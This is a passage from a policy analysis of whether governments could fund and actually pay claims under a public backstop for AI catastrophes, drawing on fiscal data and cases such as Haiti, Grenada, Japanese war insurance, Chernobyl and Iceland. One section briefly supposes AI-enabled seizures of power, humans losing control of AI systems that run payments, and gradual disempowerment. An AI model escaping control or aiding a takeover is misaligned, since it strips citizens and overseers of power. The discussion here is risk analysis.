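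The attacks of September 2001, the only real disaster in the comparison, suggest a much smaller multiple. In 2026 dollars, Trout and colleagues put the loss of life and property at $56 billion and the total, including lost output, at about $150 billion. They argue that the damage could have been considerably worse without federal intervention. The total was about 2.7 times the direct loss, a ratio that would turn $100 billion of damage into $270 billion. An AI failure might spread further by making businesses distrust tools they use every day. A total of several trillion dollars is possible, but it depends on a long collapse of confidence.

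The lost public revenue could nonetheless exceed the claims. The US federal government collected about $5.2 trillion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, or roughly 17 percent of national output. At that rate, losing between $2.4 trillion and $7.8 trillion of output would cost it between $400 billion and $1.3 trillion over five years, which is 4 to 13 times the direct damage. This averages between 1.5 and 5 percent of annual revenue, which a solvent state could absorb. Trout and colleagues measure lost output against a forecast, so revenue might grow more slowly than the government had planned without falling below its current level.

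### How far tax revenue depends on AI

A constant 17 percent may understate the loss, because an AI catastrophe would reduce the kinds of income that governments tax most heavily. Trout and colleagues report that the leading AI-related companies have accounted for about three-quarters of the returns on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, since ChatGPT launched in late 2022. By some estimates, AI-related investment contributed more than 1 percent to growth in US output in 2025.

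Their figure for that investment, some $400 billion a year, is out of date. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta alone planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Alphabet has since raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion, SiliconANGLE reported in July 2026 in *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again*. The $725 billion equals about 2.4 percent of US output. Halving it would reduce output by less than 1.2 percent, because the companies build some data centres abroad and import much of the equipment, but it would still cut taxable wages and profits in construction, electrical equipment and chip design.

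California offers the clearest evidence of how AI share prices affect public revenue, because its income tax depends heavily on capital gains, or profits from selling shares. When the California Department of Finance raised one revenue forecast, it attributed $21.2 billion of the increase to higher capital gains and $13.3 billion to tax that employers withhold from pay. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state legislature, said that most of the market's gains came from "a handful of tech companies" that investors expected to profit from AI, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *California faces $18 billion budget deficit in 2026-27*.

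On 18 November 2026 the Legislative Analyst's Office published its latest forecast, *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *State analyst warns of devastating budget deficits in California* (2026) reports that revenue is running $11 billion above the June estimates and that income tax has grown at twice its historical rate for three years. Even so, the office expects a deficit of $2 billion in 2027–28 and more than $15 billion a year after that.

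The office also modelled a crash in which share prices peak at the end of 2026 and fall during 2027. Riquelmy reports in *California advised to watch for stock market bust when budgeting* that deficits would then reach around $35 billion a year from 2028–29. The office warned that reserves and borrowing capacity would not be enough, so the state would almost certainly have to make large cuts or raise more revenue within a couple of years. California already owes nearly $30 billion that it borrowed to balance earlier budgets.

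The state would also be slow to respond. Ann Hollingshead, an analyst at the office, said in Jefferson Public Radio's *California’s budget outlook has improved, but state remains vulnerable to market downturn* (2026) that markets typically fall within hours or days, while the state plans its budget about 18 months ahead. A government could therefore commit money to schools and health care based on share prices that then collapse before the budget year ends.

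These warnings have a mixed record. In November 2025, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2025) allowed for a possible fall in the stock market. It raised its revenue forecast only temporarily, and by less than recent income tax receipts suggested. The market kept rising, and the state collected more than the office expected. Nobody can reliably predict when a boom will end, but the office's estimate of what a crash would cost does not depend on predicting the date.

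The federal government is less exposed than California because payroll taxes, which follow wages, supply about a third of its revenue. It can also run deficits more freely. But when a financial crisis cut both incomes and capital gains, federal revenue fell by about 18 percent between fiscal years 2007 and 2009, far more than output. A 20 percent fall after an AI catastrophe would be similar to the fall in a severe recession. A disaster that killed many workers or stopped essential services for months could reduce revenue much further.

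Share prices could also collapse before any catastrophe. Trout and colleagues note that disappointing profits alone could end the boom. A state that had already lost the revenue and spent its reserves would have less to pay with if a catastrophe followed.

Emergency spending would compete for the remaining revenue. Higher unemployment would increase spending on benefits and reduce income and payroll tax revenue. Hospitals, emergency services and shelters would need money immediately, and an attack using AI could also require military spending. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Congress approved more than $4 trillion in relief, far more than the government would owe for a class B catastrophe.

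A legal guarantee might make this competition for public money harder to manage. In *A framework for examining government-supported financial protection to respond to large-scale catastrophes*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) points out that an insurance programme usually obliges the government to pay the full amount promised, while ordinary relief leaves it free to help the worst affected first. The OECD therefore favours discretion for very rare events whose effects are hard to predict. An AI catastrophe fits that description, but a discretionary promise would give developers, insurers and claimants less certainty. A government short of money would have to choose between paying insured companies on time and paying for urgent relief, unless the law already ranked them.

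### What borrowing would cost

The state could borrow to spread the cost of the catastrophe over time instead of paying it all from one year's taxes. The OECD gives this access to bond markets as a main reason governments can offer more protection than insurers. If the state never repaid the principal but kept the debt's real value constant, the yearly cost would be the debt multiplied by the real interest rate (the rate after inflation).

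The table assumes that the state borrows the whole loss. It compares the interest with current federal revenue of $5.2 trillion and with the $4.16 trillion that would remain after a 20 percent fall.

| Class | Debt | Real interest at 2% | Share of current revenue | Share after a 20% fall | Share after a 20% fall, at 5% interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 billion | $2 billion | 0.04% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
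| B | $1 trillion | $20 billion | 0.4% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| C | $10 trillion | $200 billion | 3.8% | 4.8% | 12% |
| D | $100 trillion | $2 trillion | 38% | 48% | 120% |

The United States could afford the interest on a class C loss if lenders still charged 2 percent. Its revenue would fall by about $1 trillion a year, five times as much as that interest. Even at 5 percent, the interest would take 12 percent of the reduced revenue, which would be painful to pay but affordable.

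Raising the money could be harder than paying the interest. The federal government ran a deficit of about $1.8 trillion in 2025. A 20 percent fall in revenue would increase it to about $2.8 trillion, before any new spending on relief. If the state also paid $10 trillion of claims over five years, it would have to borrow almost $5 trillion a year, or 16 percent of output. In 2020, the first year of the pandemic, the deficit was about 15 percent of output. After a class C catastrophe, the state would have to borrow slightly more than that share every year for five years. If it paid all the claims in the first year, it would have to borrow more than 40 percent of output that year.

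A class D loss is beyond the state's means even if lenders remain calm. Interest of $2 trillion would take nearly half of the reduced revenue, and interest on the existing debt costs almost $1 trillion a year. That would leave roughly $1.2 trillion for everything else, less than the government spends on Social Security, the public pension system. The debt would be more than three times annual output. The IMF expected the public debt of all the world's governments to pass $100 trillion in 2024, so lenders would have to roughly double their total lending to governments.

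The government could also make claimants accept its bonds instead of cash. It would not have to find buyers, but it would owe the same interest as if it had sold the bonds. Claimants who needed cash to rebuild or pay for treatment would have to sell the bonds, probably at a discount.

### What could close the bond market

Even if lenders kept lending, they could sharply raise the state's borrowing costs. The federal government owes investors about $30 trillion, and borrowing to pay class C claims would raise the total to about $40 trillion. If lenders demanded one percentage point more on all of it as old bonds matured, the extra interest would eventually reach $400 billion a year, twice the original cost of borrowing for the claims. Higher interest would make default or inflation more likely, which would give lenders a reason to demand still more, and the state might become unable to afford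 debt that it could have afforded at 2 percent.

Many of those lenders would have lost money in the same catastrophe. Shares held by pension funds and insurers would have fallen, and Trout and colleagues point out that even insurers with no AI customers would lose money on their investments. Foreign governments might have victims and claims of their own, since businesses in many countries use the same few AI models.

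Banks could make the problem worse through what economists call the bank-sovereign loop. Banks hold large amounts of government debt. If investors doubt that the state can repay its debt, the price of its bonds falls and the banks lose capital. The state may then have to rescue them, which adds to its debt and lowers the bond price again. Weaker banks also lend less, so businesses contract and pay less tax. The loop can also start with bank losses. After an AI catastrophe, banks might lose money on loans to data centres, AI companies and businesses that could no longer operate.

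Greece went through a severe version of this in 2012, when it cut what it owed its bondholders. Greek banks were among the largest bondholders, and the losses wiped out their capital. The state then had to borrow from other European governments to rescue the banks. This kind of dependence led Turlakov to suggest high coupling ratios for banks closely tied to their governments.

The United States has better ways to interrupt the loop than Greece had. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, partly because its government-backed bonds had lost value, the Federal Reserve offered other banks loans against such bonds at face value. Greece shared the euro and could not order its central bank to do the same. But the losses on those American bonds would disappear if banks held them until the government repaid them. Such loans could not make up for a government's inability to repay.

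A disaster that is large relative to a state's economy can leave the state unable to pay its debts, as happened in Grenada. Hurricane Ivan struck the Caribbean island in September 2004, damaging most of its homes and much of its nutmeg crop. The damage was about twice the country's annual output. Within weeks the government said it could not keep paying its debts, and in 2005 it persuaded most of its private creditors to exchange their bonds for new ones that paid less interest at first and fell due much later. Grenada defaulted again in 2013, and the settlement that followed halved the principal of the 2005 bonds. The replacement bonds included a clause that let Grenada postpone payments after another severe hurricane.

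Relative to the size of the economy, Grenada's loss falls between class C and class D, the two largest classes. A class C loss would equal a third of annual US output, and a class D loss would be more than three times that output. A loss as large for the US as Grenada's was for its economy would be about $60 trillion. Grenada's case therefore supports the conclusion that a class D loss would overwhelm the state, but it gives little information about class C.

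Grenada was also a much weaker borrower than the United States. It had large debts before the storm, owed part of them in US dollars, and shared a currency with its neighbours. But the countries and institutions that could help Grenada were unharmed. After a worldwide AI catastrophe, a large state might have no comparable source of outside help.

### Why the state might be able to pay more

Frightened investors often lend more to strong governments. The financial crisis of 2008 began in the United States, yet investors sold shares and company bonds to buy US government debt. The yield on ten-year Treasury bonds fell from about 4 percent in mid-October to about 2 percent by the end of December. If an AI catastrophe had the same effect and pushed the real rate down to 0.5 percent, a $10 trillion debt would cost $50 billion a year in real interest. A state with a safe-haven currency could then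 easily pay class A and B claims. For those losses, its credit would carry right-way risk, meaning that its borrowing costs might fall as its obligations grew.

This protection is less certain for a class C loss. The federal government's debt to investors has risen from about 35 percent of annual output in 2007 to about 100 percent now. In March 2020 investors briefly sold Treasuries to obtain cash, and the Federal Reserve bought more than $1 trillion of them within about a month to steady the market. In April 2025, after the government announced large tariffs, Treasury yields rose while share prices and the dollar fell. Investors have usually bought US debt for safety when they feared for the rest of the economy. They may be less willing to do so when they doubt the government itself, and a $10 trillion guarantee would give them a reason to doubt it.

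AI could also make the state much richer before a catastrophe occurs. If AI raised output by 5.4 percent after ten years, as in the IMF estimate, the United States would produce about $2 trillion more a year, and the federal government would collect about $340 billion more in tax. That would cover the $200 billion of interest on a class C debt, but only about a sixth of the interest on a class D debt. If growth were faster than the IMF expected, the state could afford larger losses.

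The extra revenue would help most if the state saved it or used it to reduce its debt before the catastrophe. California's experience is discouraging. CalMatters' *Becerra faces a $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* (2026) reports that the state is projecting a deficit for the fifth consecutive year, even though its revenue has grown. In November 2026, however, voters approved a measure that requires the state to save more during booms and raises the limit on its rainy-day savings from 10 to 20 percent of general tax revenue.

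Future growth is a less reliable way to pay, because the catastrophe might stop it. Trout and colleagues suggest that an AI accident could set adoption back by a decade, much as accidents did for nuclear power. The state would then lose the $340 billion a year just when it needed the money. Growth also helps only if the state taxes it. If AI raised profits by replacing workers, payroll taxes could shrink, and legislators would need to tax profits or capital more heavily to collect the same share of output.

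A state that borrows in its own currency can create the money to pay every claim on time, as the United States could through the Federal Reserve. For some losses, this would work well. In the scenario that Ruffle and colleagues describe, factories and workers stand idle largely because people have lost confidence, and new money could put them back to work without raising prices much. But if a catastrophe has destroyed power stations or killed doctors, new money does not create the electricity or medical care that claimants need. Claimants use it to outbid other people for what is left, and prices rise. If prices doubled before claimants could spend the money, a $10 trillion claim paid in full and on time would buy only what $5 trillion had bought before.

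## When the institutions that process and pay claims are damaged

A state that could raise the money would still have to decide who should receive it and get it to them. Payment capacity, K, therefore has two limits:

K = min(F, P)

F is the amount the state can finance after the catastrophe. P is the value of valid claims it can authorise, check and pay in time to help. A catastrophe could leave F intact and still reduce P to almost nothing.

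### What a payment requires

Compensation for a proven loss depends on at least five things, and an AI catastrophe could damage any of them.

| What a payment needs | What it is for | A catastrophe that could break it |
|---|---|---|
| A legislature or agency | Authorising the money | A biological attack that kills or isolates legislators and senior officials |
| Records of identity and property | Showing who the claimants are and what they owned | A cyberattack that deletes public registers, or falsifies them and their backups |
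| Courts or assessors | Settling what caused each loss and how large it was | A fault in one widely used AI model that leads to millions of disputed claims |
| A payment system | Moving the money | An attack on treasury or bank computers, or a long blackout |
| Claimants whom officials can find | Receiving the money | A pandemic that kills whole families, or a disaster that drives millions from their homes |

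If each of the five had a 90 percent chance of surviving, and the chances were independent, all five would survive only 59 percent of the time. In practice, most need electricity and computer networks, so a long blackout could stop several at once.

The US nuclear regime, the model for most AI proposals, relies heavily on Congress. If losses exceed the industry's share, the law commits Congress to review the accident and take whatever action it finds necessary, but sets no money aside. A Congress unable to meet could not do this. A mass killing of its members could have lasting effects, because the Constitution allows vacant House seats to be filled only by election.

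A state can pay standard amounts more easily than it can compensate people for proven losses. In 2020 the US government sent out most of its first round of pandemic payments within about two months. It paid standard amounts, and the tax authority already had bank details or addresses for most recipients. A backstop that paid for proven losses would also need property records and assessors.

### Haiti after the 2010 earthquake

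Haiti lost much of its government in the earthquake of 12 January 2010. The official damage assessment, the Government of Haiti's *Haiti Earthquake PDNA* (2010), lists the presidential palace, parliament, the law courts and most ministry buildings as destroyed. Three-quarters of civil servants had worked in the capital, Port-au-Prince, which the earthquake devastated. According to a U.S. government fact sheet, up to 30 percent of civil servants died. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2011* (2011) cites estimates that the government lost between 20 and 40 percent of its staff. Within days of the earthquake, the United Nations (2010) reported that these losses had significantly reduced the authorities' ability to lead the response.

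The earthquake also disrupted elections and the courts. Haiti was due to elect its lower house and a third of its senate on 28 February, but the electoral council could not continue its work. The earthquake damaged 49 justice buildings and destroyed most of the judicial archives. The assessment team expected many civil disputes, which would be harder to settle because there were no land records and births, marriages and deaths were poorly registered.

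Nobody could establish how many people died in Haiti's 2010 earthquake. *Haiti by the Numbers, Ten Years Later*, from the Washington research group CEPR, gives the official toll of 316,000 along with survey-based estimates of between about 46,000 and 85,000. If the state had promised $10,000 for each death, it could have owed anywhere from about $460 million to $3.2 billion.

Donors pledged $10.7 billion for Haiti's reconstruction, more than the official estimate of $7.8 billion in damage and losses. But according to CEPR, the government received only 0.9 percent of $2.4 billion in humanitarian aid from 2010 to 2012, or about $22 million.

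The earthquake does not explain all of this. Many Haitians already thought their administration corrupt and incapable of providing essential services, and donors had similar doubts. Most landowners had no proper title deeds even before the earthquake, because the country had no land register. The disaster also cost Haiti slightly more than a year's economic output. An equivalent loss for the United States would be about $30 trillion, which falls between classes C and D.

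However, damage to public administration buildings accounted for only $595 million, or about 8 percent of the total cost. That figure leaves out the loss of the officials who died and most of the harm from losing their files. An equally costly disaster elsewhere in the country would have left far more of the government able to work.

A similar disaster in Washington would remove a smaller share of the US administration, since roughly four-fifths of federal civilian employees work elsewhere. But the federal government's payment systems are much more centralised than its staff.

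### Cyber risk to public payment systems

Most US federal bodies pay people and suppliers through one Treasury agency, the Bureau of the Fiscal Service. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, calls the integrity and security of the bureau's systems critical to the economy. GAO examined these systems after the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting initiative that President Trump created in January 2025, sent staff into the Treasury. GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) reports, as a preliminary finding, that one of these employees had access to three payment systems in January and February 2025.

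GAO made six recommendations, including making sure that staff agree to follow the security rules and setting up software to block anyone from sending unencrypted payment information. The bureau agreed with three and took no position on the rest. A June 2026 report by the Treasury's inspector general, *Fiscal Service's Sensitive Payment Systems' Controls are Generally Adequate*, was less critical, though its full title adds that "weaknesses and deficiencies exist".

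Neither audit measures how likely a catastrophic failure is. Auditors check routine precautions, and the weaknesses GAO describes would more obviously expose data than stop payments. The audits are better evidence that one agency's failure could interrupt payments across the government. The Treasury also has less to fall back on because it stopped issuing most paper cheques in September 2025.

Costa Rica has been through a smaller failure of this kind. In April 2022 criminals attacked its finance ministry's computers, and the tax and customs platforms went offline. The new president declared a national emergency in May. The ministry kept paying salaries, largely by repeating an earlier payroll, but it paid thousands of public employees, many of them teachers, late or incorrectly, even though the state was still solvent. After a catastrophe, officials could pay pensions and wages the same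 way, but new claims would have no earlier payment to repeat.

An outage is easier to recover from than false data. When a system stops, officials know it and can restore it from backups. If errors like those in Ruffle and colleagues' scenario spread through property or benefit records and their backups, the payment system might keep running but send money to the wrong people. Officials might then have to suspend all payments until they knew which records to trust.

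### What Cold War planners tried to preserve

American officials prepared for a similar breakdown after a nuclear attack. *Executive Order 11490* (1969) directed federal departments to plan for the continuity of government at every level, even after a massive attack. Its tasks for the Securities and Exchange Commission included a national system of records to establish who owned which securities. *Executive Order 12656* (1988) opens with the same aim of continuity.

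The plans for banking were more detailed. In March 1961 the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas sent banks in his district a Treasury regulation that would take effect immediately after an attack, without an official having to sign it then (Irons, 1961). Branches would have to stay open even if their head office had stopped functioning. If the authorised managers were missing, whichever employee was running that part of the business could act for them. Customers could transfer money only for certain purposes, including living costs, wages, taxes, essential reconstruction and existing debts.

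Irons also enclosed part of the national civil defence plan. The planners assumed that federal headquarters could not run most economic measures at first, even from relocation sites, so state, local and regional officials would instead freeze prices and ration essential goods. Banks would clear cheques drawn on destroyed banks. The planners expected heavily damaged areas to have no functioning money economy in the first period after the attack.

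The Federal Reserve kept several billion dollars in banknotes in a Virginia bunker until 1988, to resupply the country east of the Mississippi during a recovery, according to Brookings' *The Federal Reserve's Communications and Records Center (Culpeper, Virginia)*. The bunker's seven computers were the central hub for the country's electronic money transfers.

The planners promised much less to people who had lost property. To keep banks and businesses operating, they wanted to share war losses across the economy as far as possible, but "not to guarantee individuals against losses". A public AI backstop would promise individuals the compensation that these planners declined to guarantee.

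In *Social Structure After a Bombing Disaster* (1955), the RAND economist Jack Hirshleifer gave practical reasons why such a guarantee would probably fail if hydrogen bombs fell on the hundred largest American cities. Proof of ownership consisted mostly of paper, and the duplicates were often in greater danger than the originals. Banks kept their copies in cities, and records of share ownership were mostly in New York. Many owners would have died without a will, or with one that nobody could find. Their heirs' claims would overwhelm the courts, lawyers and accountants, who also worked mainly in cities.

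Businesses far from the bombs would need help too. Bombing would destroy a company's assets but not its debts, and its customers in ruined cities could not pay what they owed. Hirshleifer expected widespread bankruptcies across the country unless the state took special measures. He concluded that relief was probably the only compensation the state could give during the emergency, and that even a later settlement might be very unsatisfactory.

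Yet Hirshleifer thought that the legitimate authorities would have more resources and organisation than any rival and would probably prevail. Even so, he thought Congress might struggle to assemble a quorum and people might not know for some time who was legally in charge. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, is less optimistic and raises the possibility that discontent with relief and recovery could weaken federal authority or lead to martial law.

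No attack ever tested these plans. Computers have since solved part of Hirshleifer's problem by letting a government keep copies of its land and share registers in many places at little cost. Distance between the copies protects them from bombs, but a cyberattack could still alter every copy on the same network.

### When the state no longer answers to claimants

Even a state with money and working offices might choose not to pay. Hirshleifer expected that after the bombing, people whose property had survived would hold more power than those who had lost theirs, and would resist any radical redistribution. Claimants in a democracy can normally sue the government, vote against it or refuse to cooperate with it. An AI catastrophe could take those powers away without harming the state's finances.

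A group that used AI to seize power would control the treasury, the tax system and the payment computers. It might keep paying bondholders, because it would want to borrow again. It would have much less reason to compensate the people it had harmed, and judges it had appointed would be unlikely to order compensation. Past coups have failed when soldiers and officials refused to obey, but the new rulers would depend less on people's consent if AI systems could do that work.

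People might also lose control of the AI systems that ran public administration. Ministers could then approve payments that the systems did not carry out. If officials could still shut the systems down, they might pay claims slowly by hand. Otherwise, claimants would have valid claims against a government that no longer controlled its money.

Human influence could also decline gradually, without a coup or sudden failure. Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that governments respond to citizens largely because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI took over these roles, governments would have less reason to serve people, even if no one had tried to take power from the public.

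*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this future with states that live on oil income. It says countries such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman earn most of their income from oil and have little incentive to look after their people, most of whom live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which give their citizens extensive public services and many government jobs. In 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of extra spending on housing, salaries and benefits.

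The Saudi case suggests that rulers who do not need people's taxes may still pay to prevent unrest. But the king chose the amount and the recipients, whereas an insurance guarantee is supposed to entitle claimants to a definite sum. Rulers with automated police and armies would also have less reason to fear unrest. Norway, which already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, shows that a state can receive large resource revenues and remain accountable. But it still needs its citizens' work and taxes, so it does not show what would happen if a state needed neither.

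*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises two accounts of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. If the decline of human institutions also disrupted the companies and supply chains that build AI, progress might stall and governments would need their workers again. The claim that a state will lose its reason to pay therefore depends on a forecast of continued AI progress that may prove wrong.

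If the forecast is right, financial measures of the guarantee would be misleading. Taxes on AI companies could make the state richer and its bonds safer, so its credit would appear to carry right-way risk, meaning that it improves as the claims against the state grow. Credit default swaps protect only bondholders, so their price could fall even as the state became less likely to compensate its citizens.

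### Why the size of the loss can mislead

The four-class example based payment capacity only on the size of the loss, but what the catastrophe hits also matters. In each of these invented cases, the state can finance $5 trillion and claimants need the money within two years.

| Event | Loss | Claims the state can process in two years | Amount paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI failure wrecks factories and power stations but spares public offices | $1 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $1 trillion |
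| A cyberattack ruins claims records and payment computers | $100 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| A group seizes power and refuses to pay | $10 billion | $1.5 trillion | $0 |

The state pays the $1 trillion loss in full but only $20 billion of the $100 billion loss, because the smaller loss damages the offices that handle claims. If both losses happened together, the $20 billion limit would apply to all $1.1 trillion of claims, and claimants would receive less than 2 cents per dollar. The third case, the seizure of power, does the least direct damage but stops payment completely.

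An attacker can choose to strike the institutions that would pay claims, which an earthquake would hit only by chance. Records of natural disasters would therefore understate this danger to a guarantee that covers deliberate attacks.

Some of the unpaid money might only be late. If officials rebuilt the records in the third year and then paid the remaining $80 billion with interest, companies that could borrow in the meantime might lose little. But a family that needed the money for medical treatment could not wait that long.

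## What happened when past public guarantees met the disaster they covered

States have sometimes had to honour a guarantee in the middle of the disaster it covered. Japan cancelled most claims on its war insurance in 1946. The Soviet Union broke up months after promising benefits to the victims of Chernobyl, and Iceland's deposit guarantee failed in 2008 along with its banks. But Britain paid for bomb damage, New Zealand for earthquakes, and Japan for the nuclear accident at Fukushima. Few of these guarantees failed or succeeded completely, so it is more useful to compare when people were paid and what the money could still buy.

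### Japan's cancelled war insurance

During the Second World War, the Japanese state promised to cover private insurers' losses on war-damage policies, much as an AI backstop would cover insurers' losses. It also promised to compensate manufacturers for cancelled military contracts, for losses on goods it had ordered them to make, and for moving factories away from air raids. *戦争財政の後始末* (Sekino 2020), a history of how Japan settled its war finances, reports that in October 1945 the finance minister expected the state to owe the insurers about ¥31 billion. That was about 40 percent of national output in fiscal year 1944. A month later, officials put all the wartime indemnities at ¥56.5 billion, or about three-quarters of that output.

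Japan had much less to pay with than when it made these promises. In *Fiscal and Monetary Policies in the Environment of Postwar Inflation*, Japan's Ministry of Finance reports that the war destroyed a quarter of the national wealth, including four-fifths of the shipping. By Sekino's figures, manufacturing output in January 1946 was about a sixth of its mid-1930s level. The ministry estimated that people owned property worth ¥400 billion to ¥500 billion on paper, but it considered ¥150 billion to ¥200 billion of this to be without substance because it rested on government debt. Paying the indemnities would have put more money into circulation without producing more goods.

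The ministry nevertheless wanted to pay. It argued that without compensation, munitions companies could not repay their bank loans and the banks could not repay their depositors. It planned to recover part of the cost through a one-off tax on property. The Allied occupation headquarters (GHQ) overruled it. The National Diet Library's *Economic Reconstruction* dates GHQ's order to halt wartime compensation to 24 November 1945. According to a newspaper report in the archive Papers Past, one of GHQ's aims was to show the Japanese that war was unprofitable.

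According to the finance ministry's official history, the ministry itself proposed ending the payments. Sekino's account is more convincing because it quotes the ministry's plans to pay and traces the change to negotiations with GHQ between April and July 1946.

The Imperial Diet's *War Indemnity Special Measures Law* (1946) cancelled the claims by taxing them at 100 percent. Individuals could keep up to ¥50,000 of their war insurance, and companies could keep ¥10,000 of each insurance claim. The law exempted death and accident insurance and government bonds, but voided most state guarantees to companies. The state had already formally paid most claims, in deposits and certificates that claimants could not freely spend. The tax took the money back, as the Japanese historical archive JACAR explains.

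The tax covered claims totaling ¥75.9 billion, about as much as the country had produced in fiscal 1944. The Ministry of Finance figures imply that companies lost about 93 percent of the value of their claims and individuals about 37 percent. The allowance protected most small claimants from the tax, but inflation still reduced the value of their claims.

Wholesale prices rose about 25-fold between August 1945 and the end of 1947, according to figures in Sekino. Much of what claimants kept was in government bonds or frozen deposits. At first, the head of a household could withdraw only ¥300 a month for living expenses, plus ¥100 for each other member. The average individual kept 63 percent of a claim. At the end of 1947, that 63 percent would have bought about 2.5 percent of what the full claim could have bought at the surrender, though people who were able to spend the money earlier lost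 less.

The losses spread, as the ministry had predicted. After 4,695 companies reorganised their accounts, their profits and reserves could not cover almost ¥30 billion of losses, and their creditors bore more than half of that amount. Depositors lost part of their larger frozen accounts, and the state had to compensate some banks. In December 1947 the state also imposed a special tax on people who had escaped war damage. Hirshleifer expected the owners of surviving property to resist this kind of redistribution, but in Japan they faced a government under military occupation.

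GHQ's motives were partly political, so an independent Japan might have paid more of its debt in yen, but it could hardly have paid much more in real terms while its factories produced so little. American aid, worth about $1.9 billion by fiscal 1951, supplied food, fuel and raw materials, which the country needed more urgently than compensation.

### Chernobyl benefits after the Soviet Union

In May 1991 a Soviet law promised pensions, medical care, housing and other benefits to people harmed by the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident, including the workers who had cleaned up the site. The Soviet Union dissolved seven months later, and Belarus, Russia and Ukraine took over its duties to their own residents. About 7 million people in the three countries eventually qualified for benefits.

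The Soviet break-up made the cost much harder for Belarus to bear. The Soviet Union could have spread it over about 290 million people, but Belarus had only 10 million, and fallout had contaminated about a fifth of its land. Spending on Chernobyl took up 22.3 percent of the Belarusian budget in 1991. In 1994 the government charged employers outside agriculture a special tax of 18 percent of their wage bill. By 2002 Chernobyl's share of the budget had fallen to 6.1 percent.

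Inflation eroded many of the benefits. Prices rose about 26-fold in Russia in 1992 and about 20-fold in Belarus in 1994, and governments often raised payments too little or too late. Claimants legally entitled to an increase sometimes had to sue for it.

Anatoliy Burdov, a Russian who had worked on the emergency response, won his first court judgment for unpaid benefits in 1997. According to the European Court of Human Rights, officials told him in October 1999 that they could not honour two judgments because the office that owed the money did not have enough, and the authorities finally paid him 113,040 roubles, then worth about $3,900, in March 2001. By then, prices in Russia had more than tripled since his first judgment, although a Russian court had ordered an adjustment for inflation.

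In *Burdov v. Russia* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that a state authority cannot cite lack of funds as an excuse for not honouring a judgment. The court noted that Russia had paid Burdov only after learning of his complaint there. The ruling also had some effect on other claimants. Russia's Constitutional Court cited the ruling when it struck down the rules for adjusting Chernobyl benefits in June 2002, and parliament passed new ones in April 2004, according to the legal research service Lexploria.

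In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in a second case about judgments in Burdov's favour that had gone unpaid for various periods. The Council of Europe's *Reforms introduced after failure to pay compensation to Chernobyl rescue worker* describes the same problem among Russians owed pensions, child allowances and compensation for military injuries. Russia could plainly afford $3,900, so Burdov's case mainly tested its willingness to pay. A court order would have been less useful against a state that owed claimants more than it could raise.

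### Deposit guarantees with too narrow a base

Iceland's deposit guarantee, which began in 2000, promised savers at least 20,000 ECU, equal to €20,000, if a bank failed. The EFTA Court's *Judgment of the Court* (2013) explains that banks paid into a fund that had to hold at least 1 percent of the guaranteed deposits, and that they owed nothing beyond these contributions. Such a fund could pay for the failure of a small bank, but in October 2008 the three largest banks, which dominated Iceland's banking system, failed within days of one another.

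One of the three, Landsbanki, had attracted British and Dutch savers through online accounts called Icesave. The website Brussels Report puts the resulting British and Dutch claims at roughly €4 billion plus interest, or about 40 percent of Iceland's annual output. Icelandic law had tied the guarantee to the euro. The króna lost almost half its value against the euro during 2008, so the guarantee nearly doubled in cost in krónur, the currency in which Iceland collected its taxes. The guarantor faced wrong-way risk because the collapse of the banks increased the debt and weakened the currency at the same time.

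Savers' treatment depended on where they had their accounts. Within about two weeks, the authorities moved Landsbanki's domestic deposits to a new bank that the government had set up. Customers of the foreign branches lost access to their money on 6 October, and the British and Dutch deposit schemes began compensating them before the end of the year. When Britain and the Netherlands asked Iceland to repay them, Icelandic voters twice rejected the terms. An emergency law had put depositors ahead of Landsbanki's other creditors, and by 2016 the two countries had recovered what they were owed from the bank's remaining assets.

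In January 2013 the EFTA Court, which applies European market rules to Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, ruled that Iceland had not broken the law. The EFTA Court (2013) says in its summary that the directive did not require Iceland to ensure payment "in a systemic crisis of the magnitude experienced in Iceland". The court agreed with Iceland that the rules were designed for the failure of individual banks, according to *Iceland not responsible for the liabilities of its deposit insurance scheme*. The court applied the directive as it stood in 2008, before amendments gave depositors better protection.

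This ruling is compatible with the one in Burdov's case because Burdov held a final judgment against the state for a fixed sum, whereas European law had only required Iceland to set up a working scheme. Legislators drafting an AI guarantee would also have to choose between creating a fund and making the state itself liable. If they promised only a fund, claimants might have no right to more money in the largest catastrophes, when the fund would be most likely to run short.

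Much smaller losses destroyed deposit insurance funds in two American states. In March 1985 Home State Savings Bank in Ohio lost about $150 million when a fraudulent bond dealer in Florida collapsed. The loss was about 0.1 percent of Ohio's annual output, but it exceeded the reserves of the private fund that insured Home State and about 70 other savings institutions. Depositors rushed to withdraw money from the others, and the governor temporarily closed them all. Most reopened over the following weeks and months as they obtained federal insurance. Home State's depositors regained access to their savings in June, after the state helped finance a takeover.

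Rhode Island's private fund collapsed after a banker embezzled money from one small institution and depositors began to panic. On 1 January 1991 the new governor closed 45 banks and credit unions, which held about $1.7 billion in deposits, roughly 8 percent of the state's annual output. The state borrowed against future sales tax revenue to repay depositors, some of whom waited more than two years.

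Savers in both states recovered their principal because a government with its own tax revenue rescued them when the fund could not. A government could similarly rescue claimants if leading AI companies insured one another through a mutual and one very large claim exhausted it.

### Guarantees that held

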